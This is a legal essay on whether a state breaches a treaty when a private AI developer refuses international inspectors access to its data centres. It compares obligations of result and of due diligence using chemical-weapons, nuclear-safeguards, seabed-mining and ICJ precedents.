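# State responsibility when a private AI firm refuses treaty verification access

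## How a treaty that binds states reaches a private AI firm

A treaty is an agreement between states. States that agree to limit a dangerous technology often also agree to let outsiders check compliance. These checks depend on verification access, which means entry to sites, information, or technical access that lets inspectors work out whether a party is complying. The inspectors usually belong to an inspectorate, the international body that carries out a treaty's verification. Ownership raises few legal problems at missile silos and army depots, because the government that joined the treaty also controls the sites. But private companies develop most of the leading AI models and own or rent the data centres where they train them, so a government might promise inspectors access to a building that it does not own and has no legal power to open.

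If the company turns the inspectors away, whether the state has broken the treaty depends on the law of state responsibility, the rules on when a state has broken an international obligation and what follows. Lawyers have worked out these rules in detail, though for a long time they focused mostly on harm to foreigners and their property. The rules only partly settle the AI case.

### The promise belongs to the state

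The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the standard rules for making and keeping treaties. Article 2 defines a treaty as an international agreement "concluded between States in written form and governed by international law", and a party as a state that has consented to the treaty and for which the treaty is in force. A company cannot ratify a treaty, and its government's ratification does not count as the company's own promise. Article 26, which Trans-Lex's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969* (1969) reproduces, makes a treaty in force "binding upon the parties to it" and requires them to perform it in good faith.

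Inspectors who arrive at a company's data centre under a treaty have a claim against the government, but the treaty alone usually gives them no claim against the company.

Some constitutions make ratified treaties part of domestic law automatically, and in those countries a precise enough clause may bind a company in the national courts. But that effect comes from the constitution, and even there somebody has to decide which official may order a company to grant access, how much notice it must receive, and what penalty it faces for refusing. Treaties mostly leave those details to the parties.

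### How the promise gets down to the company

A treaty binds states rather than companies, so states use implementing legislation, domestic law that gives a state the powers it needs to keep a treaty. A state's parliament uses this legislation to require companies on its territory to do whatever the state needs from them to meet its treaty obligations.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, is a large-scale example of a treaty between states that reaches private firms. It bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries out its inspections. Some chemicals used in weapons are also used in inks, plastics and pesticides, so OPCW inspectors spend much of their time at ordinary commercial plants. These visits are routine inspections of declared sites,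 which are either scheduled or randomly selected. The convention also provides for challenge inspections, which are made at short notice because another state suspects a violation.

The convention would not work if it reached only governments, so Article VII requires every party to adopt the "necessary measures" to implement it in its own law, as the OPCW explains. Each party must also set up a National Authority, a government office that deals with the OPCW and with other parties. Under Article VI, as VERTIC's *National Implementation Measures* sets out, a party must make sure that toxic chemicals serve only peaceful purposes anywhere under its jurisdiction or control, which means regulating the people who handle them. According to an OPCW checklist for legislators, national law must require "natural and legal persons", meaning individuals and companies, to report to the National Authority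 whatever it needs for the country's declarations.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a manufacturer reports on its plant to its government because national law requires it. The government uses the report to declare the plant to the OPCW. When the OPCW selects the plant for a visit, it notifies the government, and national officials bring the inspectors to the plant. The manufacturer owes the OPCW nothing under the convention. It has duties only to its own government, under national law, and the government has duties to the other parties to the convention.

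Uganda's *Toxic Chemicals Prohibition Control Act 2016* is one example of such a statute. It has sections on appointing national inspectors and on who may accompany the international ones. Its enforcement part covers search warrants, entry without a warrant, the use of reasonable force, and obstruction of an inspector. The text of the convention is attached as a schedule. Under a law of this kind, a company that refuses entry has a dispute with its own country's police and courts, and the state has legal powers to act against the refusal.

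According to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), 166 of the convention's 193 parties had reported implementing legislation by 31 July 2025. The other 27 had either reported that they had no such law yet or sent no information about one, and only nine of them answered the OPCW's request for an update. These figures are self-reported, and they are a poor guide to whether inspectors could enter a site. The seven "initial measures" that the OPCW counts as the minimum for any party include definitions, prohibited activities, penalties and a National Authority, but not a power of entry. The OPCW separately tracks further measures for states with declarable industrial sites, and it credits 126 parties with adopting at least one of these.

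Some of the 27 may have no plant that an inspector would want to visit, in which case the missing law does little harm. A missing law could do more harm under an AI treaty, because computing power is concentrated in relatively few countries and a party without a statute might host the data centre that inspectors most need to visit.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the other inspectorate that writers on AI often discuss. The legal scholar Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, traces it to President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which proposed spreading peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for promises not to seek the bomb. The agency was founded four years later. Its inspections rest on safeguards agreements, which are treaties between the IAEA and a state (or, in some cases, a group of states). The state agrees to keep accounts of its nuclear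 material, accept checks on it, and give the agency's inspectors access. A private utility that owns a reactor is not a party to the agreement.

Chesterman proposes a hypothetical International Artificial Intelligence Agency modelled on the IAEA, and expects that most rules on AI would still depend on states for enforcement. That seems right, but it creates a problem because the agency, like the IAEA, would rely on governments being able to get their own companies to cooperate.

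### When a state has broken its promise

The usual starting point is the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (the ILC Articles). The commission, a UN body of lawyers that writes down and develops international law, chose the subject in 1949 and finished the articles in 2001. The UN General Assembly commended them to governments that December. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and commentators now treat them as a largely accurate account of customary law, which grows out of what states consistently do and accept as binding.

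Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct "consisting of an action or omission" is attributable to that state under international law and breaches one of its international obligations. Attribution means treating the conduct of a person or company as the conduct of a state. The conduct of ministries, parliaments, courts and police forces is attributed to the state more or less automatically. A private company's conduct ordinarily is not, although there are exceptions for companies that exercise public powers or act on the state's instructions.

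A state can be responsible for its own failure to act, even when a private company is the one refusing access. In its draft commentary on the articles, the International Law Commission (2001) observed that claims based on a state's omissions are at least as numerous as claims based on its actions, and that the two do not differ in principle. Its example is the Corfu Channel case of 1949, in which the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, held Albania responsible after mines in Albanian waters damaged British warships. The court did not need to find that Albania had laid the mines, because Albania knew, or must have known, about them and warned nobody.

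In an access case, the state's omissions are easy to identify. Parliament may never have passed an inspection law, or it may have passed one that the ministry never sent anyone to enforce. Parliament and the ministry are both organs of the state, so their inaction is clearly attributable to it. The company's refusal may matter only because it revealed that inaction.

The second element is breach. Under Article 12 of the ILC Articles, a state is in breach when its act does not conform to what the obligation requires. The International Law Commission deliberately limited its articles to how to determine that a state has broken an obligation and what follows from the breach. The treaty itself sets out what the obligation requires, so two AI treaties with differently worded access clauses could lead to opposite verdicts on identical facts.

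A state can breach a treaty without harming anyone. In the commission's example, a state that fails to enact a uniform law required by a treaty is in breach, and no other party has to show a loss. If an AI treaty expressly required states to pass an inspection statute by a certain date, a state that missed the deadline would probably be in breach even if no one had yet tried to inspect a firm. If the treaty required only that inspectors get in, there might be no breach until an inspection failed.

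Lawyers distinguish between obligations of result and obligations of conduct. An obligation of result requires a state to bring about a stated outcome, such as inspectors being let in, while an obligation of conduct requires it to make a certain effort, whatever the outcome. For most obligations of conduct that concern private actors, the required effort is due diligence. *ICJ Advisory Opinion*, an Earth.Org article discussing the International Court of Justice's July 2025 opinion on climate change, explains that what due diligence requires depends on what is reasonable in the state's circumstances and on the nature of the risk. According to Hausfeld's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion*, the court held that private conduct is not attributable to the state, but that a state may still be responsible for failing to regulate it with due diligence.

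The distinction between obligations of result and obligations of effort is less clear in actual cases. A court that sets out to ask whether a state achieved a result can end up asking what more the state could have done, which is much like asking about effort. The choice between the two readings still matters a great deal to a government facing a company that refuses access, because it decides whether a state that tried hard and failed has breached the treaty.

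### The example: a data centre that stays shut

Suppose a state has joined a treaty on advanced AI that allows an international inspectorate to visit data centres. The state has no inspection statute, only a memorandum in which a developer on its territory expresses its willingness to receive inspectors. This is voluntary access, which a firm grants by choice or under a non-binding pledge and may withdraw. A government might prefer such a memorandum because it is quicker than legislation and avoids a fight with an industry that the government wants to keep.

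The inspectorate gives notice of a visit to one of the developer's data centres. The developer refuses, arguing that the inspectors would see trade secrets. This concern may be genuine, since a visit could expose details of hardware or training methods that a competitor would pay for. Inspectors in other fields face the same objection and address it through managed access, in which the parties agree on measures to protect secrets unrelated to the treaty, such as covering equipment or limiting where inspectors may walk. Here the developer will not discuss terms, and the visit does not take place because no statute gives any official the power to order access.

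The developer has broken no treaty, because it is not a party to one, and it has probably broken no domestic law either. Any breach has to be the state's. The state passed no statute and delivered no access. Whether these omissions amount to a breach depends heavily on the exact wording of the treaty's access clause and on what the state did after the developer refused, both of which the example leaves open.

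No treaty in force in December 2026 gives an international inspectorate a right to inspect AI firms, so the example has to be invented. The European Union's AI Act binds companies directly, but it is the Union's own legislation, and the Union is an unusual case. The question is therefore one of treaty design, and the evidence comes by analogy from chemical plants, nuclear sites, seabed mining and fishing vessels.

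The Council of Europe's convention on AI is the first legally binding international treaty on the technology, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. It obliges states to adopt legislative or other measures according to the severity and likelihood of the risks, as Newsbeast's *Το Ευρωκοινοβούλιο υπερψήφισε την πρώτη διεθνή, νομικά δεσμευτική συνθήκη* reports, but it creates no inspectorate to visit companies. Existing inspectorates cannot step in either. The policy researcher Sofi (2026) points out in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* that the OPCW, despite its expertise in chemical weapons, cannot make a private company in San Francisco submit its model evaluations for outside review.

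When a private AI firm refuses to let inspectors into its data centre, there are four possible positions on whether the state has breached the treaty. The first is that a state that promised access is in breach whenever inspectors don't get it, however hard the state tried. The second is that the state is in breach only if it failed to act diligently. It can also be argued that the firm's refusal counts, in some circumstances, as the state's own act. Finally, the treaty may allow private firms to refuse, in which case nobody has breached it.

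## The view that a state is in breach whenever promised access is not given

The strictest of the four positions treats the access clause as an obligation of result. On this view, a state is in breach if it promised inspectors access to a data centre and they did not get it, regardless of who refused them or why.

The main attraction of this view is that it avoids the question of attribution. A lawyer can rely on the state's own failure to deliver access, without having to find an exception to the rule that a company's conduct is not the state's, as a case based on the firm's refusal would require. Ordinary contracts work in a similar way. If a builder promises a house by June and misses the date because a subcontractor walks off the job, the customer can complain that there is no house without first proving that the subcontractor's conduct was the builder's.

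### From the promise to the breach

If a treaty's access clause reads "shall provide access", then performing it in good faith, as Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires, seems to mean providing access. Under Article 12 of the ILC Articles, breach then depends on whether what the state did matches that duty. The ILC's commentary on Article 12 notes that some obligations require a state to take precautions or enforce a prohibition, while others require it to provide facilities. On the strict view, an access clause belongs with the obligations to provide something.

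A government's good intentions do not affect whether the state is in breach. The International Law Commission explained that, unless the treaty makes a state's purpose or knowledge relevant, only the state's act matters, so nobody has to show that the state meant harm. A state whose government wanted the inspectors admitted is in the same legal position as one whose government was glad they were turned away.

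Article 27 of the Vienna Convention bars a party from invoking its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty. The minister therefore can't rely on the most natural defence, that national law gave the government no power to open the building. Article 46 makes one narrow exception, for a state whose consent to the treaty manifestly violated a fundamentally important domestic rule about who may conclude treaties. That exception concerns whether the state validly joined, so it doesn't help a state that joined properly and then never passed an inspection law.

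Article 3 of the ILC Articles applies the same principle to state responsibility. International law decides whether a state's act is wrongful, regardless of whether the act is legal at home. The International Law Commission wrote in its commentary that conduct can be internationally wrongful even if the state's own law required it. The commission relied on a 1932 opinion from the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the ICJ, about the treatment of Polish nationals in Danzig, then a self-governing city under League of Nations protection. The court advised that a state cannot cite its own constitution against another state to evade its international obligations.

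I think advocates of the strict view sometimes rely too heavily on Articles 27 and 3 when they treat them as enough to settle the matter. The articles remove an excuse, but they do not establish what the state promised. If a treaty required only reasonable efforts to arrange access, Article 27 would not turn that duty into a guarantee of access. The argument therefore depends on the wording of the access clause.

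### What the chemical and nuclear texts promise

The Chemical Weapons Convention is good evidence for the strict view. For routine inspections of industry, Article VI provides that each party "shall grant to the inspectors access to facilities" as required by the convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. The article covers relevant facilities on the state's territory or anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control, with no exception for private ones. The annex gives the inspection team a "right to unimpeded access to the inspection site", subject to the convention's other rules and to agreements about particular facilities.

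The *Annex on Implementation and Verification* shows that the drafters also knew how to write a weaker promise. When a party has a facility on the territory of a state outside the convention, or such a state controls a place on the party's own territory, the party must take "all necessary measures" to ensure that the inspection can happen. If it still cannot ensure access, it must demonstrate that it took those measures. A party that does so has presumably met its obligation, even though no inspector got in.

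The rule for an ordinary private plant on a party's own soil has no such fallback. Presumably the drafters accepted effort in place of access when the obstacle was another state, but not when it was a company. The convention's rules on destroying weapons follow a similar pattern. A party must destroy the chemical weapons in any place under its jurisdiction or control, whether or not it owns them, but if weapons on its territory belong to another state, it need only make "the fullest efforts" to have them removed.

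This inference is strong, though a government could argue that its duty towards private plants is really the Article VII duty to adopt implementing measures, which it meets by passing and enforcing a proper law. But Article VI would then add very little. It seems more natural to read the two articles as imposing separate duties, one to legislate and one to grant access.

The nuclear text is more mixed. INFCIRC/153 is the IAEA's model for safeguards agreements with non-nuclear-weapon states that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under it, the state accepts safeguards on the nuclear material in every peaceful programme "within its territory" or "under its jurisdiction", and in any that it controls elsewhere. Those words cover privately owned reactors as well as government laboratories. For several kinds of inspection, the model provides that IAEA inspectors "shall have access" to specified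 locations, which sounds like a promised result.

But paragraph 9 of the same model requires the state to take "the necessary steps to ensure" that inspectors can do their work effectively. A government would emphasise "steps", while its critics would emphasise "ensure". The critics can also point to paragraph 19, which allows the agency's board to report the matter under the IAEA's statute if the agency cannot verify that nobody has diverted nuclear material. The board has this power whoever caused the agency's inability to verify. This is evidence that outcomes matter in the system as a whole, but a power to report a problem is not quite the same as a finding that the state broke its promise.

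An IAEA guide for governments (2014) also supports the demanding reading. It advises states to establish laws and regulations which ensure that the requirements of their agreements "are fully met", and it lists timely and adequate access for inspectors among what a state's safeguards infrastructure must provide. The guide has no legal status, as the agency points out, so it cannot add to what states promised, but it is useful evidence of what the agency expects from them.

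Governments also cannot easily claim that they overlooked private industry when they made these promises. Before the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, *Senate Executive Report 104-33* described the convention as requiring commercial chemical industries to declare their production and give an international inspectorate access. This description is legally imprecise, since the convention reaches companies only through their governments, but it shows that American legislators knew they were promising access to private companies' facilities.

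### Avena and Medellín

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) has held a state to a result that its government lacked the domestic power to compel. In 2003 Mexico sued the United States at the ICJ over Mexican nationals on death row. The Vienna Convention on Consular Relations required American authorities to tell them of their right to contact their consulate, but the authorities had not done so. In its Avena judgment of March 2004, the ICJ found this failure in 51 cases and held that the United States had to provide review and reconsideration of the convictions and sentences, by means of its own choosing.

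But individual American states, including Texas, had tried most of the prisoners. In 2005 President George W. Bush issued a memorandum declaring that state courts would give effect to the judgment. The Texas courts refused to treat it as binding in the case of José Ernesto Medellín, whom a Texas jury had convicted of murder. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court sided with Texas by six votes to three. The majority accepted that the Avena judgment bound the United States internationally, but held that it was not automatically enforceable in American courts and that the president alone could not make it so. Congress could pass a law to implement the judgment, but had not.

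Mexico returned to the ICJ with a new case, and in July 2008 the court ordered the United States to take all measures necessary to prevent the execution of Medellín and four other Mexicans while the case was pending. The federal government had already asked the governor of Texas for help, and members of Congress introduced a bill that would have given the prisoners a hearing. Congress did not pass it in time, and Texas executed Medellín on 5 August.

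In January 2009 the ICJ held unanimously that the United States had breached the July order. It also described the original Avena duty as an obligation of result, as the United States had accepted, and said the duty had to be performed unconditionally. The United States could choose the means and take a reasonable time to legislate. But obstacles in domestic law did not relieve it of the duty, and if the chosen means failed, it had to turn quickly to others that worked.

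These remarks need care because Mexico formally lost its request for an interpretation of the 2004 judgment. The court decided that the judgment had not settled the matters Mexico raised. The remarks about results appear in the court's reasoning, while the finding of breach concerned the July order. Still, they support the strict view about as clearly as any statement could. The US president tried to comply but failed because domestic law gave him too little power, and the court did not treat his efforts as performance.

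The analogy with an AI firm is weak in an important respect, because Texas is part of the United States, while a private data centre operator is not part of the state. Under the ordinary rules of attribution, the conduct of a state's regional governments and courts is the conduct of the state, so the execution was an American act in international law even though the federal government opposed it. Avena therefore supports the claim that a government cannot use its constitution's division of power to excuse a breach. It does not directly support the further claim that a state is in breach when a private party prevents it from delivering the promised result. The Avena duty was also a remedy for an earlier breach, and a court might well be stricter about remedies than about a treaty's ordinary promises.

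In one respect, though, a firm gives a state less of an excuse than Texas gave the United States. Texas has its own constitutional powers, which limit what the federal government can order it to do. A company has rights, including in some countries a right to insist on a warrant, but it has no governing powers, and in most countries the legislature could pass a law requiring it to admit inspectors. If the United States could not excuse itself by blaming Texas, it is hard to see why another state should be able to excuse itself by blaming a company that its parliament could regulate and chose not to.

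### Force majeure and impossibility

A state that has failed to deliver access might still have a defence, most obviously force majeure. Article 23 of the ILC Articles excuses a state when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond its control, makes performance "materially impossible". Under the commission's commentary, an irresistible force is one that the state could not avoid or oppose by its own means, and an unforeseen event must not have been easy to foresee. The defence does not apply if performance has only become more difficult, perhaps because of a political or economic crisis.

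Tribunals have mostly been just as strict. After French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in a New Zealand harbour in 1985, France agreed to keep two of them on the Pacific island of Hao for three years. It removed both early and did not return them. France pleaded force majeure, but the arbitrators held that this required "absolute and material impossibility", and that it was not enough for compliance to have become more burdensome.

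A company's refusal is a weak case under this test. A state can oppose it by its own means if it passes a statute that lets officials obtain a warrant, fine the company, and enter by force if necessary. The refusal is also easy to foresee, because companies that spend billions of dollars on AI can be expected to worry about who looks at their hardware, and treaty drafters have planned for trade secrets for decades.

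The force majeure defence is strongest when the state has no time to act. If inspectors are at the gate this afternoon and parliament would need six months to pass a law, the government has no lawful way to get them in that day. But Article 23 does not apply if the situation is due to the conduct of the state invoking it. Under the commentary, this exclusion is fairly narrow, since the state's role must be substantial, and a state that contributed unwittingly and in good faith may still have a defence. But a government that knew it had promised access to private sites, and left itself without any power to open them, would struggle to show that its contribution was unwitting. In an arbitration between a Libyan investment company and Burundi, the tribunal rejected a plea of force majeure because the alleged impossibility came from Burundi's own unilateral decision.

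Some private obstruction might excuse the state. The commentary gives the example of a state that loses control of part of its territory to an insurrection, and claims commissions have often excused governments for rebel attacks that they could not foresee. If an armed group seized the data centre on the morning of the visit, the state would have a credible defence. It might also have one if an employee unexpectedly destroyed the servers overnight, provided the state had a good inspection law and police ready to enforce it. A letter of refusal from the company's lawyers is very different from either case.

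Article 61 of the Vienna Convention, on supervening impossibility, is even less promising. It allows a party to end or leave a treaty if an object indispensable for carrying it out has permanently disappeared or been destroyed. If the impossibility is temporary, the party may only suspend the treaty. In the example, the data centre is still standing and its machines are running. In a 1997 dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube, the ICJ recalled that states negotiating the Convention had considered extending Article 61 to cases such as serious financial difficulties but decided against it. A party also cannot rely on the article if its own breach of the treaty caused the impossibility.

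Parliament's power to legislate also counts against this defence. As long as a new law could give inspectors access to the building, performance remains possible, and the state has not yet done what performance requires.

### Whether this makes the state a guarantor

The main objection to the strict view is that it makes states guarantee the behaviour of private companies. The law of state responsibility separates private conduct from the state's own. Critics can fairly question how much of that separation remains if a state is automatically in breach whenever a company refuses access, because the state then answers for the company's choice even though that choice is not formally attributed to it.

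Courts have sometimes shared this worry. In a 1988 case against Austria, a group of anti-abortion doctors complained that the police had not protected their demonstrations from counter-demonstrators. The European Court of Human Rights held that states must take reasonable and appropriate measures to let lawful demonstrations proceed peacefully, but "cannot guarantee this absolutely". The same court has considered a state's efforts even where it found an obligation of result. In *Colozza v. Italy* (1985), an Italian court had sentenced a man to six years in prison after a trial he did not know about. The European court treated the right to a fair trial as requiring a result, and then examined what more Italy could have done to make the right effective.

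Advocates of the strict view reply that the state chose the wording. It could have promised only to try to provide access, and the Chemical Weapons Convention shows that negotiators can write a weaker promise when they want one. Other parties may have accepted limits on their own AI industries in return for the promise of access. It would be odd to let the state keep those benefits while treating its own commitment as only a promise to try.

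I find this reply mostly convincing, but it assumes that negotiators distinguish between promising a result and promising an effort, and they may not. The international lawyer Ian Brownlie warned against imposing the distinction afterwards on treaties whose drafters did not have it in mind. One speaker in an International Law Commission (ILC) debate thought the distinction useful for explaining the law but doubted that it belonged in a codification treaty, according to the UN record. The final ILC Articles do not define the two kinds of obligation. A court would therefore start from the words and purpose of the particular clause, and it might find elements of both kinds.

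A second reply seems stronger to me. Guaranteeing that inspectors can enter a declared data centre is a far smaller commitment than guaranteeing that companies will behave well. Police officers at a demonstration face a crowd whose behaviour they cannot fully predict, and a state that promises to prevent secret misuse of AI faces companies that may hide what they are doing. Providing access is much simpler, because the state knows where the building is, the inspectorate gives notice, and the state can send police if the company refuses.

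This reply is weaker when verification includes technical access, because police officers who can open a door cannot easily make an engineer explain how a cluster of chips was used, or run a test honestly. Under the chemical inspection rules in the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, inspectors may not operate a plant themselves. They ask the facility's representative to carry out the operations they need, and the representative must do so "to the extent possible". An AI treaty could sensibly make the same division, with a firm promise of entry and a more modest one about the help that staff provide. If it used "shall provide access" for everything, the objection about guarantees would be much stronger.

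### The data centre that stays shut

Suppose the treaty in the example says that each party "shall provide access" to data centres on its territory within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country. (The chemical rules use a similar limit for getting inspectors to a site.) On the strict view, the state is in breach if the inspectors still don't have access when the 12 hours end. The breach continues for as long as the state owes them access and does not provide it.

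The developer's memorandum does not help the state. It led officials to expect a smooth visit, but the state had promised the other parties access, and the memorandum recorded only the company's willingness to give it. The minister's urgent phone calls do not help either, although they might affect what the other parties demand afterwards. Under Article 27, the missing statute is no defence. It also undermines a plea of force majeure, because the state chose to rely on the memorandum instead of passing a statute.

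The developer's concern about trade secrets could matter if the treaty provides for managed access. The state could then offer the inspectors a restricted visit on terms the treaty allows, and if they insisted on more than they were entitled to, they would be responsible for the failure to get access. But the developer in the example will not discuss terms, so the state cannot offer even a restricted visit.

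The strict view is harsher if the facts change slightly. Suppose the state does have an inspection statute, officials obtain a warrant at once, and police bring the inspectors into the building 20 hours after they arrived. The state has done nearly everything one could ask, but it has missed the deadline by eight hours and, on a literal reading, is in breach. That may be tolerable, since the breach is brief and the other parties may not care much. But a few hours could matter if someone used them to delete records, which is presumably why a treaty would set a deadline.

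The strict view is much weaker if the clause instead says that each party "shall take the necessary steps to enable access", because the state can argue that it promised to take steps, not to provide entry. It would then have to show which steps it took, and a state with an unenforceable memorandum and no inspection statute could show few.

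## The view that a state is in breach only if it failed to act diligently

A state that promised only to "take the necessary steps" towards access can defend itself by pointing to the steps it took. Supporters of the diligence view argue that courts should read most treaty duties concerning private actors as promises of this kind, because a government does not run the companies on its territory and can only legislate, supervise and punish. On this view, a company's refusal to allow an inspection puts the state in breach only if a reasonably careful government would have done more than the state did, before or after the refusal.

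More case law supports this view than supports the strict one. But nearly all of it concerns states that failed to stop private people from doing harm, which is not quite the same as failing to get inspectors access.

### From the Alabama to the Tehran embassy

In *La diligence due en droit international*, Ridings (2024) traces due diligence to nineteenth-century state practice and arbitration over neutrality in war and the protection of foreigners. The most famous neutrality case is the Alabama arbitration of 1872. During the American Civil War, a private shipyard near Liverpool built the warship Alabama for the Confederacy. The US minister in London gave the British government evidence of the ship's purpose, but the government moved too slowly and the ship sailed in July 1862. Its crew captured or destroyed dozens of American merchant ships. Britain and the United States later agreed by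 treaty that a neutral state had to use due diligence to stop such ships from leaving, and a tribunal in Geneva ordered Britain to pay $15.5 million for the damage that the Alabama and other ships had caused.

The arbitrators held that the greater the risk to the warring parties, the more care Britain owed. They also rejected Britain's plea that its own law had given it too little power to act. In the data centre example, a state without an inspection statute is therefore unlikely to be excused, even under a standard of effort.

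In the 1949 Corfu Channel case, the ICJ inferred Albania's knowledge of the mines in its waters from the circumstances, including the close watch Albania kept on that stretch of coast. The court did not assume that a state knows about everything that happens on its territory.

The Tehran Hostages case of 1980 involved private actors more directly. In November 1979 militants overran the US embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. The ICJ found that the militants were not acting for Iran during the initial attack, so it looked at what the Iranian authorities had failed to do. The authorities knew that they had to protect the embassy, knew from its calls that it needed help, and had the means to help, but they did nothing. They had dealt with an earlier attack on the same embassy that February, which made it hard to believe that they could not have acted in November. (Iran's leaders later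 endorsed the occupation, which raised a separate question of attribution.)

### Srebrenica and the pulp mills

The ICJ explained the standard of effort in more detail in its 2007 judgment in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica. The court held that this was genocide but did not attribute the killings to Serbia, because the killers were not Serbian state organs and Serbia had not directed or controlled the operation. The remaining question was whether Serbia had breached its own duty under the Genocide Convention to prevent genocide.

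The court classified the duty to prevent genocide as an obligation of conduct, meaning that a state need not succeed but must use all the means reasonably available to it. A state is responsible if it manifestly failed to take measures that were within its power and might have helped. The court looked first at how much influence the state had over the likely perpetrators, which depends partly on its distance from the events and its political and other links with them. Serbia had close political, military and financial links with the Bosnian Serbs and did nothing to restrain them, so the court found it in breach.

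Under the judgment, a state also cannot escape responsibility by showing that its best efforts would have failed. If that reasoning carries over to inspections, a government that did nothing could not defend itself by arguing that the company would have refused access anyway. The diligence view is fairly demanding in this respect, although its critics sometimes treat it as lenient.

In 2010 the ICJ applied the standard to ordinary industrial regulation. Argentina had sued Uruguay over two pulp mills that foreign companies planned to build on the river between the two countries. The court held in paragraph 187 of its Pulp Mills judgment that a duty to adopt regulatory or administrative measures and enforce them is an obligation of conduct. In paragraph 197 it explained that due diligence requires appropriate rules, "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement", and administrative control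 over public and private operators, including monitoring. A state that passes a good law but never checks whether companies obey it would fail this test.

The court found that Uruguay had breached its treaty by authorising the mills without first informing the joint river commission, and it did not ask how hard Uruguay had tried to comply. On pollution, the court examined how Uruguay had regulated the operating mill and found no proof that it had lacked diligence. The difference makes sense because Uruguay could have informed the commission without anyone else's help, while the level of pollution depended partly on how a company ran its plant. Access to a data centre falls between the two, because the company controls entry but in most countries the legislature could give officials the power to enter.

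### What "to ensure" means on the deep seabed

The closest thing to a ruling on the wording of an access clause comes from deep-sea mining. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a private company can mine the seabed beyond national jurisdiction only if a state party sponsors it. Nauru, a small Pacific island state, sponsored a company's application in 2008 and worried that it might face liabilities far beyond its means. It proposed that the International Seabed Authority, the intergovernmental body that controls the mining, ask the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) for advice. The Authority's council put three more general questions to the Chamber, which answered them in *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (ITLOS, 2011). "The Area" is the convention's name for the seabed beyond national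 jurisdiction.

The convention gives sponsoring states a "responsibility to ensure" that their contractors follow the rules. The Chamber reads this as requiring states to use their power over companies to make the treaty rules apply to contractors through domestic law.

The Chamber then held that a sponsoring state has "to deploy adequate means, to exercise best possible efforts, to do the utmost" to obtain compliance, but does not have to achieve it "in each and every case". It described this as an obligation of conduct and of due diligence. The French and Spanish texts of the convention support this reading because they use *veiller à* and *velar*, which suggest watching over something more than guaranteeing it.

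The Chamber's reasoning was a compromise. It would be unreasonable, the Chamber thought, to hold a state liable for every violation by every person under its jurisdiction. But it would also be unsatisfactory to rely only on the rule that private conduct is not attributable to the state, since a state could then ignore what its companies did. The duty to ensure falls between these extremes. A state must take measures within its own legal system, and they must be "reasonably appropriate" for securing compliance. (The Chamber separately held that a contract with the company cannot replace such measures.)

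This helps a government argue that "ensure" means only diligent effort in the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, where the state must take "the necessary steps to ensure" that inspectors can do their work. It helps much less with the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a party "shall grant" inspectors access, because the Chamber was not interpreting a promise to provide something.

Besides the word "ensure", the Chamber relied on a provision of the seabed convention that exempts a sponsoring state from liability for damage caused by its contractor's violations if the state has adopted appropriate laws and administrative measures. The Chamber used this exemption to clarify what diligence requires, and an AI treaty might not contain one. A mining contractor also has to follow many technical rules at sea for years, and no government could guarantee that it will keep all of them. A government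 could much more easily guarantee entry to a declared data centre.

#### Riskier activities and stricter diligence

ITLOS described due diligence as a "variable concept" that changes with scientific knowledge and the risk of the activity. Mineral exploration is generally riskier than prospecting, and exploitation is riskier still, so a sponsoring state must take more care as its contractor moves from one stage to the next. Different minerals may also call for different standards. The Alabama arbitrators applied much the same idea to warships. A fixed standard would require too much supervision of harmless activities or too little of dangerous ones.

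Applied to AI, this would mean that a state owes more effort over a data centre that trains the most capable models than over one that hosts shopping websites. The required effort could also rise without any change to the treaty. A state that relied on a company's cooperation when its models were weak might have to legislate once they became dangerous, and its past practice would be a weak defence if it did not.

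#### Duties that belong to the state itself

The Chamber distinguished the duty to ensure that a contractor behaves in a particular way from what it called direct obligations, which a sponsoring state must meet independently of that duty. These include taking a precautionary approach, applying best environmental practices, and helping the Authority control activities on the seabed. The Chamber separated them because a sponsoring state's role goes beyond supervising its contractor. A state that refused to help the Authority would breach its own duty even if its contractor had behaved perfectly.

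Cooperating with an inspectorate looks like a direct obligation, which an advocate of the strict view might cite in support, but a state can owe a duty directly without having to guarantee the result. In paragraph 124, the Chamber held that the duty to assist the Authority, though direct, "is to be met through compliance with" the due diligence obligation. It also noted that most of the direct obligations are worded as duties to ensure compliance with a specific rule.

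The distinction is still useful for AI inspections. A state can do some tasks without the company's cooperation, such as answering the inspectorate's notice, issuing visas and sending officials to the site. A state that neglected these tasks could hardly blame the company's refusal.

### The 2025 climate opinion

In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the ICJ had to explain how a state could be responsible for greenhouse gas emissions, most of which come from private activity. It answered that a state can be responsible for its own failure to regulate, for example by not adopting the laws and regulations needed to limit emissions by private actors under its jurisdiction.

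That reasoning fits the data centre example well, with an inspection statute in place of emission limits. The court also described the required diligence as stringent because the threat to the climate is so serious, while allowing for differences in states' capabilities.

Yet the opinion treats only some duties as obligations of conduct. The court held that states have an obligation of result to prepare and communicate national climate plans under the Paris Agreement, and an obligation of conduct to pursue domestic measures to achieve the aims of those plans. An AI treaty could also combine the two, for example by making it an obligation of result to pass an inspection law.

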